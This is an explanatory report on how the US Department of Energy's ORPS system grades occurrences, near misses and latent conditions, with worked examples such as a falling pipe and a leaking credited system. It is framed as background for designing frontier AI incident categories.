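# How the US Department of Energy Grades Near Misses and Latent Conditions, and What This Suggests for Frontier AI

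## The reporting system and the terms it uses

The Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS) is the central database where the US Department of Energy (DOE) collects reports of accidents, mishaps and discovered faults at its laboratories, nuclear weapons plants and cleanup sites. DOE launched it in 1990, and by August 2018 it had received more than 72,000 reports, according to DOE's *ORPS Training Module 1* (2018). That is roughly 2,500 a year. The reports range from deaths, fires and radiation doses to late safety tests and equipment that would not have worked if needed. DOE grades every report, so it has had to decide how serious an event is when nobody got hurt. Anyone who writes incident categories for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them) has to make the same decision.

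### Who runs the sites, and why they report

DOE's sites do very different kinds of work. Some are research laboratories with particle accelerators, some maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and some exist mainly to clean up after earlier weapons production. The cleanup alone covers 15 sites. As of April 2026, DOE thought it could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion, according to *DOE Contracting* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

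Companies, universities and consortia run most of the sites, and federal employees do little of the daily work. The contractors operate the government-owned sites under what are called management and operating contracts. According to the Department of Energy, the model dates from the Second World War, when the Army's Manhattan Engineer District, which built the first atomic bombs, used it to recruit leading scientists and engineers. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In fiscal year 2015 the government spent almost $19 billion on 22 of these contracts, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016).

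DOE governs its own staff through internal directives called orders, but issuing an order doesn't by itself bind a private contractor. The rules for ORPS are in DOE Order 232.2A, *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), which DOE amended in October 2019. An attachment to the order, the Contractor Requirements Document, sets out the rules for contractors. The head of the local DOE office decides which contracts need it, a contracting officer writes it into them, and the contractor must then pass the requirements on to its subcontractors at any tier. A contractor's reporting duty is therefore a term of its contract. A University of California laboratory contract, for instance, lists the amended order with the date December 16, 2019, about ten weeks after DOE approved the amendment.

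The same mechanism makes it hard to say whether the 2017 order is still in force, because even if DOE cancels an order, a contractor stays bound by it until somebody changes the contract. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory in Illinois, marks the order as removed from its contract on August 18, 2026. Five days earlier, DOE had released a batch of about 58 revised or cancelled directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The timing suggests a connection, though the Berkeley notice doesn't mention the occurrence order. Occurrence reporting itself seems likely to continue. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), an order on sharing lessons that was approved on August 5, 2026, still requires headquarters to collect and analyze occurrence reports, among other material. The Department of Energy's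 *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) has applied in place of the 2017 order at facilities under that office since August 2025.

### Who does what

Under the Department of Energy's 2017 order, the facility manager finds the causes of an occurrence, carries out the corrective actions, and prepares and sends the report. This person has direct line responsibility for operating the facility and the authority to order physical changes to it. At a contractor-run site, the facility manager is normally an employee of the contractor.

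The facility manager's counterpart at DOE is the Facility Representative, who monitors the facility and receives the contractor's notifications. The Facility Representative reviews whether the contractor judged an occurrence's significance acceptably, approves or rejects the final reports on the most serious occurrences, and refers unresolved disagreements up the management chain.

The program office sits above both. It is the part of DOE headquarters that pays for the work at a site and is in effect its customer. Program offices watch the reporting data for signs of weak performance. They also decide which of the lowest-grade reports must go into ORPS and which can stay in a site's own records. A separate headquarters office for environment, health, safety and security runs the database and looks for trends across the department. The Office of Enterprise Assessments checks how well everyone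 implements the order.

Berkeley Lab, a DOE research laboratory run by the University of California, sets out its reporting process in its safety manual, as revised in May 2024. Workers who notice something unsafe or abnormal must promptly report it to their division. The division and the laboratory's safety staff compare it with DOE's criteria. If it isn't clear whether it meets them, the division director, who acts as the facility manager, makes the final decision. The safety staff then notify DOE's local site office and enter the report in ORPS. The manual covers subcontractors but not visitors or students who are on site without doing contracted work. When employees of another DOE laboratory have a reportable event at Berkeley, their home institution reports it.

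The contractor that had the problem usually makes the first decision about whether it is reportable. DOE can overrule that decision, but only if the Facility Representative knows about the problem. How well the grading works depends a good deal on whether the criteria leave the contractor room to choose.

### What ORPS is for and what it leaves out

Under the Department of Energy's 2017 order, ORPS is meant to tell officials about events that could harm the public, workers, the environment, or DOE's missions or credibility, and to help sites learn from one another. The department's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) lists three uses: leadership notification, situational awareness, and analysis and prevention. The first and third roughly match the two purposes in the order.

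One database and one set of grades have to serve both purposes, though each needs a different kind of report. An official who may have to answer questions the next morning wants a short notice quickly, especially when the consequences are bad or embarrassing. An engineer at another site wants to know why a valve failed, and can learn as much from a failure that hurt nobody as from one that put someone in hospital.

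The order also excludes safeguards and security events from ORPS, such as a guard-force failure or a breach of access rules, unless they have another consequence that meets a reporting criterion. Staff may not enter classified information or controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that falls short of classified). If an occurrence involves classified information, the site must still file a report within the normal time limits, with the sensitive content removed. Staff may not enter incidents of counterintelligence concern in the database or even refer to them there. The naval reactor program sets its own requirements. Sites must still make any reports they owe to other agencies.

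The remaining reports are fairly open to the public. Only authorized users with a federal identity badge and a need to know can log in to the database, but final reports become public automatically, and the person who wrote a report is supposed to review it for public release beforehand. The Department of Energy's *ORPS Training Module 2* (2018) describes a public dashboard of final reports. In 2020 the department was also posting a summary and a full listing of newly submitted reports every working day. Outsiders can therefore study the system in some detail, but a low number of public reports in a given year doesn't mean there were few security incidents.

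### Events, conditions and barriers

The Department of Energy's 2017 order defines an occurrence as an event or condition that adversely affects, or may adversely affect, people, property, the environment or DOE's mission. "May adversely affect" covers cases without harm, and could cover almost any fault, since nearly every fault might eventually hurt someone. But a site has to report an occurrence only if it meets one of the order's numbered criteria.

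An event is "something significant and real-time that happens", such as a pipe break, a loss of power or an injury. A condition is a state that somebody finds, whether or not an event produced it, that may be bad for safety, health, quality, operations or the environment. Conditions are usually faults in design or management. DOE's examples are calculation errors, design anomalies and signs of weakness in a management process. If a pressure relief valve bursts, that's an event, but if an engineer discovers that the valve was the wrong size all along, that's a condition.

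A barrier is a physical or administrative control that separates a person from a hazard. DOE counts protective equipment, written procedures, supervision, warning devices and solid objects as barriers. A foreman who stops a crew from opening a live electrical panel is a barrier, and so is the padlock on the panel. The definition concerns only people, so on a literal reading, an earth bank that keeps spilled oil out of a river isn't a barrier.

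In his work on organizational accidents in the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason drew a distinction between active failures and latent conditions that is useful for reading the order. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone close to the work, such as an operator who turns the wrong valve, and its effects show almost at once. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or maintenance staff have left in the system, often without knowing it, and it can remain for years until it combines with a local trigger. Reason pictured an organization's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through when the holes in all the slices line up. Removing latent conditions means finding the holes while other slices still cover them.

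DOE's order has no category called "latent condition". Its closest term is "condition", which also covers things that aren't latent conditions. For example, old radioactive contamination on a floor is a condition, but it may be only the residue of a past event and not a weakness that could cause future harm. DOE defines a condition as an "as-found state", and the reporting process starts when facility staff become aware of it, so a latent condition enters ORPS only after someone finds it. The number of such reports from a site therefore depends on both how many weaknesses it has and how hard its staff look for them, and the count alone can't separate the two.

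### The safety papers of a nuclear facility

The operator of a nuclear facility must have a DOE-approved documented safety analysis, which provides the basis for judging whether a control has failed. The analysis sets out the hazards, the accidents they could cause, and the controls the operator relies on to prevent or limit those accidents. These are called credited controls.

In a hypothetical building, workers open drums of plutonium-contaminated waste, sort the contents and repack them. The worst plausible accident is a fire in an open drum, with smoke that carries plutonium out of the building. The safety analysis shows that people living nearby could receive a harmful dose unless fans draw the smoke through filters. The fans and filters are therefore safety-class equipment, which is equipment needed to limit the public's exposure to radioactive material. An air monitor that sounds an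 alarm in the sorting room mainly protects the workers. It would be safety-significant equipment, which isn't safety-class but makes a major contribution to worker safety or to defense in depth (having several independent protections, so that one failure isn't enough to cause an accident).

The building also needs technical safety requirements. These turn the analysis into rules for operating the building day by day. In the hypothetical building they might say that:

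- the total amount of plutonium inside must stay below a fixed figure;
- nobody may open a drum unless the fans are running;
- technicians must test the filters every twelve months.

The third kind of requirement, a periodic test, is called a surveillance requirement. If the technicians run the test in month fourteen and the filters pass, nobody was in danger, but the operator relied for two months on filters it could no longer show were sound. If the filters fail, the building may have lacked one of its main protections for an unknown part of the past year, and nobody inside would have noticed.

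The analysis that identifies which equipment matters for safety can also be wrong, even if all the equipment in the building is working perfectly. For example, an engineer might find that the analysis assumed smaller drums than the ones now arriving. DOE calls this an unreviewed safety question. The term covers situations where an accident could be more likely or more severe than the analysis allowed, a new type of accident could be possible, a margin of safety could be smaller, or the analysis may be inadequate in some other way.

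DOE can treat a degraded barrier as a reportable fact because the parties have agreed beforehand, in these papers, which controls count and what each must be able to do. An inspector can then compare the fan with the requirement. At a site without such papers, an inspector has much less to compare with. Berkeley Lab isn't a nuclear facility, and its manual marks all the criteria on safety analyses, technical safety requirements and safety-class equipment as not applicable. When a protection weakens there, staff have to fit it under a more general criterion, such as those on defective parts or uncontrolled electrical energy, or a manager has to decide that it deserves a report anyway.

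### The ten groups of criteria

The Department of Energy's 2017 order sorts its reporting criteria into ten groups, by subject.

| Group | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operational emergencies | Emergencies as DOE's emergency-management order defines them |
| 2 | Personnel safety and health | Injuries, exposures, fires, explosions, hazardous energy |
| 3 | Nuclear safety basis | Broken safety requirements, faulty safety analyses, lost controls against an accidental chain reaction |
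| 4 | Facility status | Degraded safety equipment, safety shutdowns, counterfeit or defective parts |
| 5 | Environmental | Releases of pollutants, damage to ecological or cultural resources |
| 6 | Contamination and radiation control | Lost radioactive material, spread of contamination, radiation doses |
| 7 | Nuclear explosive safety | Damage to a nuclear explosive, breaches of the handling rules |
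| 8 | Packaging and transportation | Accidents and rule violations in moving hazardous material |
| 9 | Noncompliance notifications | Written notices from outside regulators |
| 10 | Management concerns and issues | Concerns that managers raise, near misses to injury, matters likely to trouble the public or the press |

Each criterion has a code that gives its group, subgroup (if any) and number. Criterion 3A(1), for example, is the first in subgroup A of Group 3 and covers violations of technical safety requirements. One occurrence can meet several criteria, and the site must record all that apply. A fire that sets off the sprinklers in the drum building could belong in Group 2 as a fire and in Group 4 because it triggered safety equipment.

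The groups are organized by subject matter, so most of them include both cases where harm occurred and cases where it didn't. Group 2, for example, covers deaths as well as the discovery of a live circuit that nobody touched. Latent conditions have no group of their own. A violated safety requirement belongs in Group 3, and a filter that has stopped working belongs in Group 4. A weakness that fits no specific criterion is reported to ORPS only through Group 10, and only if a manager thinks it is important enough.

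## How an event gets its report level and what the level requires

Every criterion in the ten groups has a report level of High, Low or Informational, so staff find an occurrence's level by matching it to a criterion. The level determines how soon they must tell DOE, how much they must write, and whether a DOE official must approve the final report.

### What the levels mean

Under the Department of Energy's 2017 order, an occurrence is High if it meets any of these conditions:

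- It affected the safety or health of workers or the public, the environment, regulatory compliance, or public or business interests.
- It broke a regulatory requirement and created the potential for actual harm.
- It could have interrupted the site's mission and needed prompt action.
- It reflected degraded safety, so that managers had to step in promptly and change normal operations to keep the facility safe.

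A Low occurrence doesn't meet these conditions but involves an injury, a release to the environment, damaged equipment or hazardous circumstances. DOE allows more time for the written account. An Informational occurrence is neither High nor Low, and is generally a safety, environmental or mission concern, or something others could learn from.

These conditions would be hard to apply to each event as it happens. Almost any injury affects a worker's health, for instance, so a strict reader could rate every sprained wrist High. DOE therefore applied the conditions in advance. The order gives each criterion a fixed level, and site staff only have to decide which criteria the facts meet. In January 2026, DOE counted 70 criteria, of which 29 are High, 21 are Low and 20 are Informational.

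The report level can seem out of proportion to the injury. *General Occurrence Reporting Training* (Ruocco, 2018), a DOE training module, describes an operator who felt a mild shock in his thumb while plugging in a fan with a frayed cord. The site nurse checked him and he went back to work. The correct criterion is 2D(1), unexpected contact with a hazardous energy source, which is High. In another example, an employee slips on black ice, breaks an ankle and needs surgery. That falls under 2A(5), which is Low, unless the employee spends five days or more in hospital.

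This ranking is backwards if the level reflects harm done. It makes more sense if the level reflects the harm that type of event could do, since a live circuit that tingles one person's thumb might kill the next person. DOE's own descriptions differ. In the order, report levels reflect the "impact" of an occurrence, while Ruocco describes them as reflecting "perceived risk", which fits the fan better.

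Severity still matters, because many criteria have numerical thresholds. Staff apply these by measuring or counting something, so they don't have to judge how bad the event was. An injury that keeps someone in hospital for more than 48 hours is Low, and at five days it becomes High. Radioactive contamination found on site outside the controlled areas is Low if it is between 10 and 100 times the value in DOE's radiation protection rule, and High if it is more than that.

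Berkeley Lab's manual also says that most criteria have a specific threshold, which makes categorizing straightforward. It describes one exception, Group 10 (management concerns and issues), as more subjective. The criterion for management concerns alone has historically produced about 30% of the laboratory's reportable occurrences. The manager's judgment in this group decides only whether to report an event, because all three of the group's criteria, including the one for near misses, are Informational. The order has no step for raising a near miss to High on the grounds that it could easily have killed someone. A near miss gets a higher level only if it also meets a criterion in another group.

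### Codes and multiple criteria

Staff write the level after the criterion's code, so a violation of a technical safety requirement is "3A(1), High". When staff record several criteria for one occurrence, the highest level applies to the whole report, so an occurrence that meets four Low criteria is still Low.

One of Ruocco's case studies is a grass fire near the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground waste repository in New Mexico. The wind pushed the fire to within 300 yards of the facility, and two of the plant's firefighters suffered second-degree burns over 10% of their bodies. The manager on duty declared an operational emergency and evacuated the site. The fire met four criteria:

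| Criterion | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1(1) | High | Declared operational emergency |
| 2A(5) | Low | Burns over more than 5% of the body |
| 2B(4) | Informational | Wildland fire that could threaten a facility |
| 10(3) | Informational | Likely concern among officials, press or public |

The report is High because of the emergency declaration. Without it, the other three criteria would have made the report Low, even though two firefighters were burned. Recording all the criteria makes this less of a problem, because an analyst who searches the database for burns will find the fire whatever its level.

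### From discovery to the final report

When something goes wrong, facility staff must first make the facility safe, and under the Department of Energy's order, reporting must not interfere with that. The reporting deadlines still start at discovery, which the order defines as when facility staff "discover or become aware of an event or condition".

The contractor must categorize the occurrence within two hours of discovery by comparing the facts with the criteria and recording which criteria apply. This often takes a specialist. Ruocco notes that staff may need a medical professional to classify an injury or a radiological control professional to classify contamination. At Berkeley Lab, if the division director is away and time is short, the safety staff can make an initial decision and confirm it with the division later.

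The contractor then notifies the Facility Representative. This initial notification covers, as far as the contractor knows them:

- the categorization and all the criteria that apply;
- where the event happened and what it was;
- the date and time of discovery;
- the effect on the facility's activities;
- what staff have already done about it.

The contractor next enters a written notification in ORPS. For Low and Informational occurrences, this document is also the final report. A High occurrence needs a separate final report, which the Facility Representative must approve or reject. If the Facility Representative rejects it, they must give the reason in the report's comment field, and the contractor must then either submit a revised version or file an update that explains the delay and estimates a new date.

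| Step | Counted from | High | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorize | Discovery | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Initial notification to DOE | Categorization | 2 hours | 2 hours | Close of next business day |
| Written notification in ORPS | Categorization | Close of business, 2 business days | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| Final report | Initial categorization | Close of business, 60 calendar days | Same document as the written notification | Same document as the written notification |
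| DOE approval or rejection | Final report | 14 calendar days | Local procedures | Local procedures |
| Resubmission | Rejection | 21 calendar days | None set | None set |

High and Low occurrences have the same deadlines for the first two steps, so DOE's local office should hear of either within four hours of discovery. Notice of an Informational occurrence can take much longer. The order defines a business day as the normal administrative day, such as Monday to Friday from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., even at a facility that runs around the clock. If a night crew discovers an Informational occurrence on a Friday evening and categorizes it before midnight, the contractor has until the close of business on Monday to tell DOE.

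A note in the order also allows all of these deadlines to be extended to "as soon thereafter as reasonably possible".

### A puddle in the hallway

Two hours is a short time, so it matters when discovery happens. Ruocco gives the example of an operator who sees water in a hallway and notes that it is unusual, but gets distracted by another task. Later he remembers the water and tells his supervisor, who goes to look and realizes that a credited system, one that the facility's safety analysis relies on, is leaking. According to Ruocco, discovery happens when the supervisor realizes this.

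Suppose the operator sees the puddle at 9:10 a.m. on a Friday and tells the supervisor at 11:30, and the supervisor traces the leak at 11:50. The deadlines depend heavily on which of them made the discovery.

| | Discovery by the operator | Discovery by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Time of discovery | 9:10 a.m. | 11:50 a.m. |
| Latest time to categorize | 11:10 a.m. | 1:50 p.m. |
| Latest time to notify DOE (High or Low) | 1:10 p.m. | 3:50 p.m. |

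If the operator's sighting counts, the contractor missed the first deadline twenty minutes before the supervisor had even heard about the puddle.

Ruocco's answer is defensible. Water on a floor could come from a mop bucket, and a site that had to start a two-hour countdown for every puddle would spend much of its time on harmless spills. A contractor also can't categorize a leak in a credited system before anyone knows the leak exists.

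But the answer is hard to reconcile with the Department of Energy's order. In the order, facility staff include people who are assigned to the facility and know the area, which would normally include the operator. He was aware of the water and had noticed that it was out of place. The order also states that discovery is *not* the time when someone determines that an event or condition is reportable, and Ruocco repeats this on the same slide. Yet at 11:50 the supervisor learned that the leaking system was a credited one, which is most of what makes the leak reportable. The slide also defines discovery as the point at which *knowledgeable* facility staff become aware. The puddle example depends on the word "knowledgeable", which isn't in the order's definition.

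Ruocco's second example raises the same problem. Workers are transferring liquid from Tank 1 to Tank 3 when an operator notices the level dropping in Tank 2. He tells the supervisor, who reviews the transfer and finds that they are draining the wrong tank. Ruocco again counts discovery from when the supervisor finds the error. Here, though, the operator had already seen the event itself, because Tank 2 should not have been draining. Under the order's wording, the earlier discovery time seems right in the tank example and at least arguable in the puddle example.

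This problem had already come up under an earlier reporting manual. The Department of Energy kept a list of official interpretations of that manual, and the version last updated in January 2008 has an entry for "Discovery date and time".

The choice has little effect on when the written reports are due, because their deadlines run from categorization, but it has more effect on what they can show about a site. With discovery at 11:50, a contractor that categorizes the leak at 1:20 and notifies DOE at 2:30 has met both deadlines. The report will mention the two hours and forty minutes between the first sighting and the supervisor's finding only if its writer chooses to describe them. An analyst who measures promptness from these times would learn how quickly sites act after a supervisor understands a problem, but not how quickly workers pass on what they see, and a hidden fault can remain unaddressed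 for a long time before a supervisor understands it.

### When the facts change

Staff often have to categorize an event before they know what happened. If the facts are unclear and the event may be reportable, Ruocco advises treating it as reportable and upgrading or downgrading it later. Under the Department of Energy's order, the contractor must reconsider the categorization as new information comes in. If the categorization changes, or if conditions at the facility get worse, the contractor must notify DOE again.

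For some criteria, DOE expects the first decision on report level to be provisional. After a possible radiation exposure, staff should decide promptly, using field instruments if workers' dosimeter results aren't available yet, and may change the decision once the dose is confirmed. For the serious injuries in 2A(5), the contractor relies on the initial diagnosis but has to re-evaluate if it turns out to be wrong.

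The Friday leak's report level would rise if the water were coming from a fire sprinkler system that the safety analysis relies on, and the leak had left too little pressure for the sprinklers to work. The leak would then meet criterion 4A(1), degraded safety equipment, which has a report level of Low. If the facility manager categorizes it at 1:20 p.m., the contractor must notify DOE by 3:20. The written report is due two weeks later.

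At 4:00 p.m. the manager learns that a crew at the other end of the building never got the message. Under a technical safety requirement, work with open waste drums must stop within an hour if the sprinklers are out of service, but the crew kept working for three hours. This meets criterion 3A(1), so the occurrence is now High. The contractor adds 3A(1) to the report alongside 4A(1) and notifies the Facility Representative a second time. The written notification is now due by the close of business on Tuesday, and the contractor must also send DOE a final report with causes and corrective actions.

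The 60 days for that final report run from the *initial* categorization. In this case the difference is less than three hours. But if a contractor discovered the violation after seven weeks, on a literal reading it would have eleven days left to write a High report on an event it had treated as Low.

### What the level doesn't decide

A High report level doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation. Under the Department of Energy's order, the contractor investigates every reportable occurrence by its own local procedures, using a graded approach in which more significant matters get more effort. The facility manager chooses the scope and tools, and must consider the event's potential significance as well as its actual significance. A manager can therefore, and sometimes should, investigate an Informational near miss more deeply than a High report about a mild shock.

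The level determines how much of the investigation the contractor must report to DOE. A final High report must include the causes and corrective actions that the contractor identified, with standard codes for the causes. It must also include the extent-of-condition review (a check for the same problem elsewhere) if the contractor did one. Low and Informational reports don't have to include any of this. Ruocco lists causes and corrective actions among the optional parts of a report, which sites complete according to their own procedures.

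DOE's Facility Representative approves or rejects a High report "on the basis of compliance with the Order". An approved report should therefore have all the required parts and follow the rules, but approval isn't a finding that the corrective actions will work. The Facility Representative separately reviews how the contractor judged an occurrence's significance.

These rules suit the notification purpose of ORPS better than its learning purpose. Officials hear quickly about High and Low occurrences, and DOE gets a full account of the High ones. But an engineer at another site can count on finding the identified causes only in High reports. Near misses and management concerns are Informational, so their reports may omit the causes, even though the order lists learning opportunities for others among its reasons for that level.

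### Informational reports that stay at the site

Some Informational reports never reach ORPS, because program offices can let sites keep them in local issues management systems, the databases where sites track problems and fixes. Under the Department of Energy's order, program offices cannot do this for High and Low reports.

Berkeley Lab can leave an Informational occurrence out of ORPS and record it in a site database if the rest of DOE is unlikely to learn anything from it and DOE's local site office agrees. The manual doesn't mention the program office at this step, so the program office has presumably delegated the decision. DOE's local staff still know about the occurrence, but other sites and the public won't find it in ORPS. The laboratory also records events that meet none of DOE's criteria so that it can track them and look for trends, which means its records include events that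 ORPS doesn't.

Informational reports made up about a third of the 4,027 reports in ORPS for fiscal years 2022 to 2025. The Department of Energy notes that the true number of such events is probably higher, because many may be recorded only in local systems. The missing reports aren't a random sample, since each program office can set its own rule and sites like Berkeley leave out the cases they consider least instructive. A program office could in principle keep every near miss out of ORPS, except those that also meet a High or Low criterion. If one program office has more near misses in the database than another, its sites may be more dangerous or more willing to report, or the office may require them to submit more of their Informational reports.

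## How near misses and management concerns are defined

Group 10 of the Department of Energy's 2017 order contains three criteria. Criterion 10(1) covers management concerns, 10(2) covers near misses to injury, and 10(3) covers matters likely to trouble officials, the press or the public. DOE sometimes calls all three "management concerns", after the group's title, but only 10(1) depends on a manager being concerned.

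### What counts as a near miss

Under 10(2), an occurrence is a near miss only if all of these are true:

- Something physically happened.
- It was unexpected or unintended.
- No barrier stopped it from having a reportable consequence.
- "Happenstance was the main reason" that nobody suffered a reportable injury.

The word "physically" rules out faults found before they have any effect and mistakes that stay on paper, such as a lifting plan that lists the wrong weight. Because the criterion concerns injuries, a forklift that stops an inch short of a chemical tank is a near miss only if the spill could have badly hurt someone.

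The avoided injury must also be one that would have been reportable under Group 2, such as a broken arm or an injury requiring more than 48 hours in hospital. Staff therefore have to estimate how bad an accident that didn't happen would have been. The order doesn't specify how likely the injury had to be.

The order treats "no barrier" and "happenstance" as equivalent, but an event can fit the first description without quite fitting the second. Suppose a worker sees a load falling and jumps clear. No barrier protected him, since DOE's examples of barriers are things like equipment, procedures and supervision, yet his quick reflexes weren't quite chance. Most people would call this a near miss, and a site would probably report it as one.

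A near miss can involve an injury. The Department of Energy's *ORPS Group 10* (2025), a summary of eight years of reports, explains that 10(2) also covers minor injuries below the Group 2 thresholds. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, reported an incident in which a worker bruised a foot during hoisting operations as a "Near Miss to a Serious Occupational Injury".

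### Five versions of a falling pipe

The Department of Energy's summary includes, among its examples of near misses, a 2021 report whose title describes a nine-foot steel pipe, weighing about 33 pounds, that fell out of its brackets while a crew was modifying a scaffold. The title doesn't mention whether anyone was underneath. Under criterion 10(2), both that and why the pipe hit nobody matter a great deal. The table applies the criterion to five hypothetical versions of such an event.

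| What happened | Near miss under 10(2)? | Where else it could go |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe falls where people often walk, but nobody is there | Yes | – |
| The pipe falls in an area that the crew had closed off and emptied | No | 10(1) |
| The pipe falls, and a barricade keeps a worker out of its path | No | 10(1) |
| The pipe falls and narrowly misses a worker | Yes | – |
| An inspector finds the pipe loose before it falls | No | 4C(3) if a part is defective, otherwise 10(1) |

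When a pipe falls onto an empty floor, it matters why the floor was empty. If people use the area all day and the pipe happened to fall during lunch, chance prevented the injury. If the crew had closed the area, a barrier prevented it. A pipe that falls in a corner nobody ever visits is harder to classify. No barrier kept people away, but nobody was likely to be hurt, and the order gives no threshold for deciding such cases.

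That version isn't a near miss, because the barricade worked. But the pipe still came loose, and the barricade may have been the only protection left. Under 10(2), it makes no difference whether the barrier that worked was one of five or the last one. If the manager isn't concerned enough to report the event under 10(1), it may go unreported.

Protective equipment also counts as a barrier, so on a strict reading, it isn't a near miss if the pipe hits a worker's hard hat and the hat saves him from a concussion. DOE isn't always this strict. In a summary on the importance of reporting near misses, the Department of Energy (2019) described a worker at its Idaho cleanup project who tripped over a concrete wall while raking asphalt, fell about five feet into a drainage ditch, and landed partly on his head with his hard hat still on. DOE presents this as a near miss, although the hat may have prevented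 a serious head injury.

The loose pipe is a latent condition. Criterion 4C(3) covers defective items whose failure could endanger workers. However, the Department of Energy's order counts an item as defective only if it doesn't meet a commercial standard or a purchasing requirement. If the bracket was sound and somebody forgot to tighten it, the site can use only criterion 10(1).

Any of the five versions could become a High report under criterion 4B(1) if a senior contractor manager formally stops the work for safety reasons and requires corrective actions before it resumes. A less cautious manager who warns the crew and carries on may have an Informational report or none.

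### Broader definitions

DOE's criterion used to be broader. Under the order in force before 2017, a near miss was an event where something unexpected or unintended physically happened, or where no barrier, or only one, prevented a reportable consequence. A ruling made under that order, in the Department of Energy's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions on DOE O 232.2* (2013), confirmed that the criterion applied to every kind of reportable event, not only injuries and exposures. The barricade version would have counted if the barricade had been the only barrier, and so would a near miss to a chemical spill.

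The change helps to explain why two of the five examples in the Department of Energy's 2019 summary fit 10(2) poorly:

- At Hanford, a cleanup site in Washington state, a worker found the end cap missing from a 277-volt heating wire. He barricaded the area, and electricians later confirmed that the conductors were exposed. No event had occurred.
- At Los Alamos, a specialist entered a room while a low-oxygen alarm was sounding, shut off a valve that was releasing liquid nitrogen, and left. The alarm was a barrier, and he walked past it on purpose.

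Both cases date from August and September 2017, before contractors started using the new order on October 1, but DOE still quotes the new definition at the top of the summary.

A 2004 procedure at the Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) went further still. It defined a near miss as an abnormal condition, event, hazard or incident that had caused no visible harm but could lead to moderate or serious harm if nobody corrected it. Harm included injury, property damage, environmental impact and disruption of the site's work. A minor accident also counted as a near miss if a slight change in distance or timing could have made it significant.

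NETL would probably count all five versions of the falling pipe as near misses, including the loose pipe that never fell. Its examples of near misses include ice on stairs, a damaged ladder still in service, a fire extinguisher that doesn't work, someone riding a lawnmower on uneven ground, and "inadequate training or no training at all".

NETL's definition has the advantage of catching latent conditions early. Workers also don't need to work out which barrier stopped what before filling in a form, which the laboratory required within 24 hours of an occurrence or abnormal condition. But the definition has no obvious limit. A damaged ladder might be one near miss, or one for each day it stays in use, or one for each person who climbs it. A count of such reports would depend mostly on how often people looked and how they divided up what they found.

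CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), written by a research organization for the US Defense Department, takes a middle position. It defines near misses as events that could have had serious consequences for people or property but had few or none. The loose pipe doesn't count because it isn't an event. The barricade version arguably does, because a heavy pipe falling toward a worker could have killed him, whatever stopped it. Unlike DOE's definition, which depends mainly on why the result wasn't worse, CNA's depends on how bad it could have been.

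DOE's narrow test gives a cleaner set of cases for a central database. If sites apply it properly, every report describes an event in which luck prevented harm that a barrier should have prevented. NETL's definition seems better for collecting reports from frontline workers. A site can use both, since DOE's order lets local procedures require additional reporting.

### The manager's catch-all

Criterion 10(1) covers any event, condition or series of events that meets no other criterion but that the facility manager or line management considers significant for safety, or a concern for that facility or others in DOE. For example, three loose pipes in a month could justify a report even if no single one would.

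Staff can check some facts when they apply the near-miss criterion, such as whether anything fell and whether a barricade was in place. Under 10(1), the condition for reporting is the manager's judgment. If the loose pipe doesn't concern the manager, the site breaks no rule by not reporting it. DOE's Facility Representative can challenge that judgment but can't point to a threshold that required a report.

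A 2019 Los Alamos report is titled "Management Concern: Brass Fitting Failed During Pressure Test". The laboratory might also have considered 10(2), because a fitting that breaks under pressure is a physical event and possibly an unexpected one. But pressure tests are meant to find weak fittings, and crews commonly stand clear during them. If this crew did, a barrier protected them and 10(1) was the right choice.

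The Department of Energy (DOE) describes Group 10 as a way for managers to record significant events that may not meet any other criterion but expose weak planning, communication or supervision. Reason called these weaknesses latent conditions, and it's hard to set a numerical threshold for any of them. A criterion based on judgment can catch problems that nobody thought of when DOE wrote the order, but two managers can judge the same problem differently and both still follow the order.

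### Public and press concern

Criterion 10(3) covers any occurrence that may cause significant concern among state, tribal or local officials, the press or the public. It also covers anything that could damage DOE's credibility or lead to inquiries to headquarters. The criterion doesn't require any danger, so it may apply if the pipe falls inside a closed area with nobody at risk but a television crew films the crash.

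To use this criterion, staff have to predict how outsiders will react. They seldom use it, and the Department of Energy found too few reports under it to draw department-wide conclusions.

The Informational level is a poor fit for the criterion because a reporter may call headquarters before the contractor's notice is due. The Department of Energy's order partly addresses this by requiring prompt notice to the headquarters emergency center when an event has broader implications.

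An evacuation may need to be checked against both 10(1) and 10(3). In its 2013 answers, given under the earlier order, the Department of Energy advised sites to check every evacuation against Group 10, including precautionary ones. The earlier order's evacuation criterion exempted precautionary evacuations, which managers order in case something is wrong. Such an evacuation could still attract press coverage or reveal that the same piece of equipment keeps failing. The facility-status group in the 2017 order has no separate criterion for evacuations, so the advice is probably more useful now than in 2013.

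### Why a mild shock outranks a falling column

Near misses are always graded Informational, the lowest report level, even when someone could have died. Contact with hazardous energy is graded High, the highest level. Criterion 2D(1) covers any unexpected or unintended personal contact with a hazardous energy source, such as a live circuit, steam or pressurized gas. It requires no minimum level of injury, which is why the mild shock from the frayed fan cord was graded High.

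In September 2018, a crew at Los Alamos was hoisting a 48-foot, 7,000-pound steel column when the main hoist rope failed. The column crashed into other steel structures but injured nobody. According to the Department of Energy's 2019 summary, the rope's outer sheath showed only minor wear and hid critical damage to the load-bearing core. A month later, rigging failed at a non-DOE construction site in Evanston, Illinois. Steel beams fell 30 feet, killing one worker and severely injuring another.

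Los Alamos reported the column as a near miss, which on its own is graded Informational. The exposed wire that the Hanford worker found would now be graded Low under 2D(2), which includes the discovery of uncontrolled hazardous energy. The wire would therefore have a higher grade than the column, even though the column could have killed several people and nobody touched the wire.

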